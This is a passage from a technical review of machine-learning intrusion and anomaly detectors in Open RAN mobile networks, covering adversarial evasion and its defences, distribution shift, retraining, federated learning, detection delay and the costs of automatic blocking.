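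In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) moved the experiment to an over-the-air testbed with one device and one jammer. They tested a classifier that used spectrograms (images of signal strength by time and frequency) and another that used four KPIs: signal quality, throughput, error rate and transmission format.

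| Study and input | Accuracy before attack | Lowest accuracy under attack | Under attack, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues, synthetic signals | 99.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| Chiejina and colleagues, spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Chiejina and colleagues, KPIs | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

With only two classes, random guessing would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the attacker controlled the detector's output. Chiejina and colleagues describe the attack's aim as making a jammed signal look clean, which alone would leave clean signals correctly classified. The 0% accuracy therefore suggests either that they calculated accuracy on jammed signals alone or that the attack also changed clean signals.

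The attack also degraded the real connection. With the jammer on, the altered data kept the xApp from triggering the switch to a more robust format, so throughput fell and more data blocks arrived damaged. The attack was fast enough to alter the data before the xApp read them, although the control loop took only 56 milliseconds with KPIs and 546 milliseconds with spectrograms.

These results probably favour the attacker, who had complete knowledge of the model in both studies. Chiejina and colleagues call this highly practical because O-RAN is open, but open interfaces do not by themselves reveal the internal settings of a vendor's model. An attacker without those settings would first have to build an approximation of the model. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), a survey, notes that someone with network access could do this by sending the model many queries. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven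 Open RAN Apps* (2025) examines attacks in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. The altered spectrograms also looked different to a person, so a separate plausibility check might have caught them.

Evidence on connection management xApps, which choose the cell that serves each phone, is harder to compare. *Rogue Cell* lists an earlier evasion attack on one of these xApps, with adversarial training as the defence. These xApps have no single correct answer for each input, so network performance is a more useful measure than classification accuracy.

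Applying these results to intrusion detectors is an inference. It is fairly strong for jamming detectors, because Chiejina and colleagues' xApp had to detect a jammer and used KPIs that a security xApp might also use. It is weaker for an autoencoder or a model that analyses message sequences. Signalling records consist of message types and identifiers, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts as they could a signal measurement. The attacker would also have to keep the message sequence consistent. These constraints may make evasion harder, but no published test has measured by how much.

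### Making the model harder to deceive

Chiejina and colleagues' main defence was distillation, which trains a second neural network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The first network "softens" these probabilities during training by dividing its raw scores z by a number T, called the temperature:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the raw scores for "jammed" and "clean" are 4 and 0. The probability of "jammed" is 98% at T = 1 but only 60% at T = 10. The second network learns from these less extreme probabilities as well as from the correct labels, which is meant to make its decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input.

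Distillation restored accuracy to 96% with spectrograms and 98.3% with KPIs, and throughput returned to roughly its level without evasion. However, Chiejina and colleagues describe no attack adapted to the distilled model. They leave several stronger attacks for future work, including one that Carlini and Wagner developed years earlier, partly to show that distillation could be defeated in image recognition. Their results show that distillation stopped two standard attacks, but an attacker who knew about the defense might still succeed.

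Adversarial training adds altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. In the same experiments, it helped little with spectrograms and somewhat more with KPIs, and distillation did better in both cases. The comparison put adversarial training at a disadvantage because the added examples were all altered at one strength, while the strongest attacks in the test were five times as strong. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns more generally that a model may learn to resist only the alterations in its training data, and that the extra computation may be more than some radio-network equipment can handle.

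### Protecting and checking the data

Access control is meant to prevent the alteration. If the SDL allowed only one trusted component to write a given type of record, a malicious xApp could not change the detector's input, however much the attacker knew about the model. Balint and colleagues note that the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group has proposed protecting the RIC's internal interfaces with mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity, and OAuth authorisation.

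The attacker started with write access in every evasion experiment, so none of them measured the effect of access control. Even correct access rules would not prevent every attack. In the traffic-steering system that Dayaratne and colleagues describe, an xApp collects KPIs from E2 nodes and writes them to the SDL for other xApps. This xApp needs write permission, so an attacker who took it over could still alter the data.

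Digital signatures could reduce the need to trust such intermediaries. If an E2 node signed each report, the detector could verify that nobody had changed it on the way. But software on the RIC often transforms the data. In Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, a separate service converts raw radio samples into spectrograms before storing them. The node's signature would not match the spectrogram, so the service would have to sign the spectrogram itself, and the detector would have to trust the service. A compromised node could also sign false measurements. There appear to be no published experiments on signed SDL records, so it is not known how well they would protect against evasion or how much delay they would add.

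Cross-checking is the only one of these defences that can reveal false data from a node with valid credentials. MARRS, the detector in *Rogue Cell*, had an F1 score of 0.978 against a malicious cell that did not try to evade it. An attacker who knew that MARRS compares cells could make false reports more consistent with those of neighbouring cells. This might limit how many extra devices the malicious cell could attract, but the experiment did not test such an attack.

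The value of cross-checking depends on whether the sources are independent. Comparing reports from ten cells offers little protection against a malicious xApp that can change all of them in a shared database. If the detector also received some data by another route, such as directly from the O-DU through a dApp, the attacker would have to compromise two systems and keep their data consistent.

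## What happens when a detector meets a live network?

A detector can begin to fail because the network around it changes, even if no one tampers with its data. Operators install software, add cells and adjust settings, and subscribers change their habits. The data the detector receives then differs from the data it was trained on, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

The best long-term evidence comes from models that forecast traffic or find faults. A search found no published measurements of an attack detector running in a commercial Open RAN network, though it covered few statements by operators and vendors.

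### Three kinds of shift

A supervised detector estimates P(y | x), the probability of the label y ("attack" or "normal") given the measurements x. Three things can change after training.

The first is P(x), the mix of measurements. Suppose a software update makes the O-DU choose faster transmission formats, so that ordinary phones resend more data. An autoencoder trained before the update then raises false alarms, because the normal traffic in its training data had fewer retransmissions. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) calls this kind of change virtual drift, and illustrates drift with a model trained only on data from a suburban region.

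The share of attacks, P(y), can also change. Suppose a cell normally handles 10,000 connections an hour, 20 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal connections. It raises 19 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. During a match at a nearby stadium, the cell handles 100,000 connections an hour, still 20 of them malicious. The detector still raises 19 correct alarms, but now about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real falls from 66% to 16%, even though the detector's error rates stay the same. A real crowd would also congest the cell and change the measurements, which could raise the error rates. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing detectors in the 5G core network, therefore recommends keeping the natural imbalance between normal and malicious traffic in the test data.

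Finally, the relationship between measurements and labels, P(y | x), can change. If someone invents an attack that uses a message sequence previously seen only from legitimate phones, the same x now has a different label. This is called real concept drift, and monitoring the measurements alone may not reveal it.

### Four years of an operator's data

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) studied the LTE network of a major US carrier in and around a large city. Their data, which they extended in a later version of the paper, run from January 2018 to March 2022 and include daily values of 224 KPIs for each of up to 898 base stations. The models forecast six of these KPIs 180 days ahead to help the carrier plan capacity, and do not look for attacks.

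The error in forecasts of traffic volume jumped in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, and fell later that year. It rose again gradually from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. The pattern was the same for four types of model and for training sets ranging from one week to one year. A better model or more training data would therefore not have prevented the loss of accuracy.

Besides the pandemic, Liu and colleagues name new equipment, software upgrades and changes to the carrier's KPI definitions. A changed definition could be a particular problem for an attack detector, because a counter could jump overnight while the radio conditions stayed the same.

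Models can also go out of date much faster. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) describes decision trees that predicted dropped calls at individual base stations. When the researchers trained them on one hour of data and applied them to the next hour, accuracy fell by 12%. An hour is a small sample, so chance may explain part of the fall. The network had more than 13,000 base stations, so keeping a separate model up to date for each would take considerable work.

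### A wind farm in the North Sea

The clearest example of a learned detector in a commercial Open RAN network comes from an offshore wind farm. *Anomaly Detection in Offshore Open Radio Access Network* (Ahmad, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a private LTE network run by Boldyn Networks. Its nine cells cover about 300 square kilometres and serve ships whose crews maintain the turbines. Each ship has a router with two modems, and a modem that lost its connection needed five minutes to reconnect. Restarting a modem before it lost its connection was quicker, and the other modem could carry the traffic in the meantime.

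Ahmad and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide when to restart a modem. The router supplies signal strength, signal quality and delay every five seconds. The researchers kept every second sample and grouped six of them into a sequence covering about a minute. They labelled the data using two months of records showing when engineers had intervened by hand. The engineers had typically acted 5 to 20 minutes after a problem began, so the researchers assumed an average response time of 10 minutes.

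| Measured weekly, except complaints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One modem disconnected | 170 | 20 |
| Both modems disconnected | 25 | 1 |
| Manual actions | 25 | 1 |
| Automatic actions | 0 | 170 |
| Response time | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Complaints per month | 20 | 2 |

These are large improvements for the people on board, but they do not measure how accurate the LSTM is. Ahmad and colleagues published no false-alarm rate for the live system, and once the system has restarted a modem, nobody can tell whether that modem would have failed. They also did not compare the LSTM with restarting each modem at regular intervals, which might have prevented many of the same failures. Differences in weather between the two periods could also have contributed to the improvements.

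The detector looks for poor connections, whatever their cause. A jammer could trigger it, but restarting the modem would not stop the jamming.

### An office building in Cambridge

In *SpotLight*, Sun, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used a commercial-grade 5G Open RAN network that they ran for over a year in a five-storey office building in Cambridge, England. Their main tests used one cell and up to eight stationary devices with scripted traffic. Their system collects more than 600 measurements every 100 milliseconds, about two-thirds of which describe the servers and network links that run the base station software.

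SpotLight checks the data in two stages. A small model near the base station generates 150 examples of how each measurement might normally develop, and uses them to set upper and lower bounds. If the real values stay within the bounds, the check ends. Otherwise, a larger model in the cloud treats the suspicious values as missing and estimates them from the rest of the data. SpotLight reports an anomaly if the real values also fall outside the second model's normal range.

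Sun and colleagues tested the two-stage detector on interference from a radio transmitter, overloaded processors and a congested fronthaul link. The average F1 score was 0.94. In the scenario with five devices, the first stage alone had a precision of 87% and a recall of 95%. Adding the second stage raised precision to about 96% and left recall almost unchanged. The best competing method had a precision of 71% and a recall of 92%.

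SpotLight also detected unplanned faults. A network card's driver was using processor cores reserved for the base station, a second time service was disrupting clock synchronisation, and a software bug made the O-DU drop all packets after long periods of heavy traffic. It also detected interference between neighbouring cells. The tests did not include attacks, apart from the artificial interference, which resembles jamming.

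To keep false alarms rare in daily operation, SpotLight reports a problem only if ten consecutive 6.4-second windows are anomalous. Sun and colleagues calculate a "precision" of 0.0002 for a one-hour period, by which they presumably mean the probability of a false alarm. They then ran the system for an hour that contained no anomalies and saw no false alarms. This test is far too short to confirm the figure, because a system that averaged almost three false alarms an hour would still have a 5% chance of producing none.

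### A new cell or a new network

The SpotLight tests did not include a major network change. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how such a change affects a similar detector, which also learns the distribution of normal KPIs. Their over-the-air 5G testbed used open-source base-station software, two programmable radios and commercial phones.

After the researchers added a cell, the detector mistook the new cell's interference for an anomaly and raised many false alarms. Without adaptation, its accuracy was only 30% to 50%. Most of the traffic still resembled the training data, and only about 8% differed strongly from it, so comparing overall averages before and after the change could easily have missed the problem.

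Sun and colleagues had counted interference between cells as an anomaly. Both teams' labels are reasonable, because engineers looking for faults want to know about interference, while engineers who have just added a cell expect some. An operator who reuses a detector for a different purpose may therefore need new labels even if the radio data have not changed.

Moving a detector to a different network is a harder test. A search found no O-RAN attack detector trained on one network and tested on another, but researchers have tested detectors for ordinary network traffic this way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on a public dataset from 2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has the same features and types of attack.

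| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 89.7% | 68.3% | 0.776 |
| AdaBoost | 87.7% | 36.7% | 0.517 |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 23.5% | 0.381 |

XGBoost missed more than three-quarters of the attacks, but almost all its alarms were correct. An analyst who checked only the alarms would therefore think the detector was working well.

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its accuracy fell to 38% on data from another network. Part of the fall may have come from using only the seven features that both datasets shared. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) compared four model designs on industrial networks. All four did equally well on the network they were trained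 on, but their performance collapsed on two others.

Radio measurements may transfer better or worse than these traffic records. In the DAST tests, the trained baseline MSCRED had an F1 score of 0.247 on replayed commercial traffic, which is a discouraging sign.

### Noticing a shift

An operator who cannot prevent a shift can at least try to detect it early. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses it in an xApp to monitor AI models that process radio signals. For each window t, the xApp calculates a statistic Sₜ that does not require the correct answers, and updates a running total:

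Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − δ/2)

Here μ₀ is the normal average of the statistic, and δ sets how large an increase the operator cares about. The xApp raises a drift alarm when G exceeds a threshold h.

In an invented example, S is an autoencoder's average reconstruction error, with μ₀ = 0.005, δ = 0.002 and h = 0.030. In normal conditions, each window lowers the total by 0.001 on average, so it stays near zero. If a software update raises the average error to 0.009, each window adds 0.003 on average, and the alarm comes after about ten windows. Doubling h would roughly double this delay but make false drift alarms much rarer, because under the paper's assumptions the average time between them has a lower bound that grows exponentially with h.

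These guarantees depend on a good estimate of what is normal. In the paper's experiments, a short calibration period led to more false alarms than the method was designed to allow. Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, also criticise existing drift detectors for being too sensitive to noise and for assuming that the data's properties stay constant.

Drift alarms can also miss a real decline in performance. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its performance targets for up to five months, but its precision at a fixed threshold fell sharply during that time. Neither of the two drift indicators the researchers monitored explained the fall.

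After a drift alarm, the easiest response is to set a new threshold. If the software update raised the 99th percentile of normal errors from 0.020 to 0.035, moving the threshold to 0.035 would return the false-positive rate to about 1%. The detector would then miss any attack with an error between 0.020 and 0.035. Only a model that had learned the new normal conditions could recover the lost sensitivity.

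### Retraining

Operators often retrain models at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing a forecasting model every 7 to 365 days with one trained on the latest 14 days of data. The table shows the change in average error compared with a model they never retrained. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Interval | Traffic volume | Peak users | Call drops | Gaps in voice calls | Retrainings |
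|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −40% | −55% | +48% | −0.4% | 169 |
| 30 days | −31% | −44% | −0.8% | +3% | 39 |
| 90 days | −17% | −16% | +8% | +42% | 13 |
| 180 days | −12% | −0.3% | −4% | +76% | 6 |
| 365 days | −2% | −5% | −6% | +6% | 3 |

Weekly retraining worked well for traffic volume but made forecasts of call drops much worse. Call drops come in bursts, so two weeks of recent data may not represent the following months well. Discarding older data also removes examples that could become relevant again. Attacks are even rarer and more irregular than call drops, so a detector retrained only on recent data could become worse at detecting them. Chatzimiltis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they updated their flood detector with new data alone.

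LEAF retrains only when the model's errors change. It finds the ranges of the most important measurements where the errors are largest. It then removes less useful examples from the old training data and adds more examples from those ranges. In one case study, this reduced the error in traffic forecasts by about 33%. It also required up to 77% fewer retrainings than a regular schedule.

An attack detector could not easily use the same trigger, because no one automatically learns which attacks it missed. With a traffic forecast, the operator can calculate the error automatically once the forecast date arrives and the actual traffic is known. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) also depends on this feedback, which it uses to correct forecasts without retraining.

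Retraining also takes time, mainly because it requires new data. In Yu, Shen and colleagues' experiment, the anomaly detector needed 20 minutes of continual learning after the new cell went live to regain 95% of its best performance. Training a new model from scratch took 21 minutes, so starting from the old model saved only one minute.

RANPilot, a system by Yu, Shen and colleagues, prepares the detector before a planned network change, such as adding a cell. It replays recorded KPIs for the parts of the network that will stay the same and simulates the new cell's signal, interference and fronthaul traffic. The operator trains the detector on this artificial data, then makes final adjustments with real data. They report an accuracy of 89.1% to 97.5% from the start, and an adaptation time of 1.3 to 2.4 minutes after the change. Because the operator has to describe the new configuration in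 advance, the method cannot prepare a detector for a sudden crowd or an unknown attack.

### Federated learning

A detector trained at many sites should meet more varied conditions than one trained at a single site, but operators may not want to pool sensitive data. With federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and returns the result for another round. The usual method, federated averaging, weights each site by its number of training examples, nₖ:

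w = Σₖ (nₖ / N) wₖ, where N is the total number of examples

If training gives a parameter the value 0.2 at a site with 3,000 examples and 0.6 at a site with 1,000, the shared value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The larger site has more influence, so the shared model may be a poor fit for a small site with unusual traffic.

Nguyen, Badrudeen and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN*, applied this method to NetsLab's flow records. They divided the training data among five simulated sites, each with a different mix of attacks, and trained the shared Transformer for ten rounds. The model analyses eight consecutive records at a time.

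The model identified the type of attack with 94.9% accuracy, but its average F1 score over the five types was 0.81. It recognised 98% of two common kinds of flood but 33% of the rarest kind, ICMP floods. The five categories do not include normal traffic, so the results show how well the model tells attacks apart, not how well it detects them, and they give no false-positive rate.

All the data also came from one testbed. The simulated sites differed in their mix of attacks but not in equipment, radio conditions or users. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained centrally or at a single site, so the benefit of sharing is unknown. The federated detector that accompanies Genesys Lab's dataset identified anomalous traffic and the type of network slice with over 99% accuracy, but the tests ran on an emulator and used mostly simulated attacks.

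Federated learning does not solve the shortage of labels either. A site can train on labels the model assigns to new data, but Albaseer, Hamood and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Zero-Touch O-RAN Framework for Federated Few-Shot IDS* that this spreads errors when the model's confidence is too low. They use a language model to check labels.

### When the detector learns the attack

Every method of adapting a detector has to select which new data to treat as normal. If the selected data include an attack, the detector learns to ignore that attack. An attacker can exploit this by changing the traffic so gradually that each step looks like ordinary drift.

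Slower adaptation is only a partial answer, as an invented example shows. A detector compares today's signalling load with the average of previous days and raises an alarm if today's load exceeds that average by more than 10% of the original load. The load then grows by 1% of its original level each day.

| Baseline | Distance between today's load and the baseline | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day | 1% | No |
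| Average of previous 30 days | About 15% | Yes |

The detector never raises an alarm with the one-day baseline, even after the load has doubled. It does with the 30-day baseline, but it would raise the same alarm if the growth came from new subscribers. No choice of baseline can distinguish the two causes from this measurement alone.

Automatic retraining after a drift alarm has a similar weakness. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes a group of autoencoders that vote on whether the data have drifted. If enough of them detect drift, the system replaces them all with new ones trained on data collected since an earlier warning, and updates the threshold. This is sensible after a software update, but if an attack caused the drift, the new autoencoders would treat the attack as normal. RANPilot's final adjustment raises the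 same concern, because it prioritizes the new data that differ most from the familiar pattern. In a security detector, someone would need to check those data before they were used for training.

An operator can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed collection of recorded attacks and testing every updated model on it before use. This would show whether the model can still detect known attacks, but not whether it has learned to treat a new one as normal. Running the old and new models side by side for a while would at least show where their outputs differ. A record of planned changes would also help, since drift is more suspicious when no software update or new cell explains it.

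Federated learning gives an attacker another way to attack, because a compromised site can send false parameters. The coordinator cannot check the site's data directly because it never receives them. Nguyen and colleagues say that their experiment does not demonstrate resistance to poisoned updates or backdoors. The forecasting results in *LEAF* do not address such resistance either, because nobody was trying to mislead the models.

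### Detection delay

Papers often report a model's running time and compare it with the near-real-time RIC's limits of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The total delay also includes the time to collect the data, send them to the model and confirm the alarm. For most detectors, collection takes by far the longest.

| Detector | Data it needs | Time to collect | Model run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatzimiltis and colleagues, floods | 3 reports, 5 seconds apart | 10 seconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
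| Alimohammadi and colleagues, false KPIs | 10 reports, 1 second apart | About 10 seconds | 7 milliseconds for 50 devices |
| Sun and colleagues, faults | 10 windows of 6.4 seconds | 64 seconds | About 0.3 seconds per 5 seconds of data |

The last run time follows from Sun and colleagues' estimate that the larger of their two models uses about 6% of a graphics processor. All three models are fast enough to keep up with the incoming data. But two of them spend 10 seconds collecting data, and a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds completes 100 cycles in that time.

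A detector with a long window can raise an alarm before an attack has lasted the whole window. Suppose a detector averages a measurement over 10 seconds and raises an alarm when the average rises by 0.4. A flood that raises the measurement by 1 triggers the alarm after 4 seconds. One that raises it by 0.5 takes 8 seconds, and one that raises it by 0.3 never triggers the alarm. If the detector checks the average every 2 seconds, each detection can take up to 2 seconds longer.

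Detectors that do not have to fill a window of data can react sooner. Some of 5G-Spector's rules need only the latest message, and messages reached the xApp in under 0.3 seconds on average. Det-RAN's prototype met its limit of 2 milliseconds, according to IMDEA Networks.

A slower detector can still be useful against an attack that lasts for hours, but if it needs a minute of data, it gains little from running on the near-real-time RIC. SpotLight's ten-window rule would also miss any attack shorter than about a minute.

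### The cost of blocking the wrong phone

Automatic responses save time, but they turn false alarms into service problems. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the harm that a correct response prevents and C the harm that a mistaken response causes. Responding automatically is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an attack does twice as much harm as wrongly disconnecting a phone. Automatic disconnection then makes sense if more than a third of alarms are real. In the stadium example, 66% of the detector's alarms are real on an ordinary day, but only 16% are during the match. An operator who leaves automatic blocking on during the match would cut off about 100 legitimate connections an hour, when the cell has the most users.

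The right response therefore depends on how much disruption it causes as well as on the detector's accuracy. The offshore network can tolerate many unnecessary restarts because each ship has a second modem. Switching a phone to a more robust transmission format, as Bogucka and colleagues do after a jamming alarm, reduces capacity somewhat but keeps the phone connected. Disconnecting an E2 node could affect hundreds of phones, so the operator would need far stronger evidence.

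Blocking can also hide the detector's mistakes. Once the network has disconnected a phone, it receives no more data that could show whether the phone was harmless. An operator could still collect some of this evidence by starting with a mild restriction, or by having a person investigate a random sample of alarms.

### Detectors in commercial service

The experiments closest to commercial service are mostly the ones furthest from attack detection:

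| Study | Network | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Working LTE network of a US carrier | Forecast KPIs |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Working private LTE network, Open RAN | Find failing modem connections |
| Sun and colleagues | 5G Open RAN in an office, run by researchers | Find faults and interference |
| Yu, Shen and colleagues | Laboratory 5G testbed | Find anomalies, predict service quality |
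| Genesys Lab | Emulator with replayed user traffic | Detect mostly simulated attacks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Testbed recordings, simulated sites | Identify the type of attack |

The wind farm deployment shows that an operator can run an LSTM in a commercial Open RAN network and let it act automatically. The deployment provides no evidence about how often such a model would detect an attack or mistake a fault for one.

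*Protecting the intelligent network* (Daniels, 2026) introduces an October 2026 TelecomTV panel on Open RAN security with specialists from AT&T, Swisscom and Ericsson. Its topics include the SMO's role in secure automation, the changing requirements of multi-vendor networks and the need for a zero-trust architecture, in which no component is trusted by default. The introduction gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts and does not report whether any of the three companies has a learned intrusion detector in service. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's requirements for alarms and security counters specify what equipment should report but do not measure how well a detector uses those reports.

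Companies may well have run trials without publishing the results. They could release useful figures without exposing subscribers' data. Examples include the number of alarms per cell per month, the share that analysts confirmed as attacks, and how both changed after software updates.
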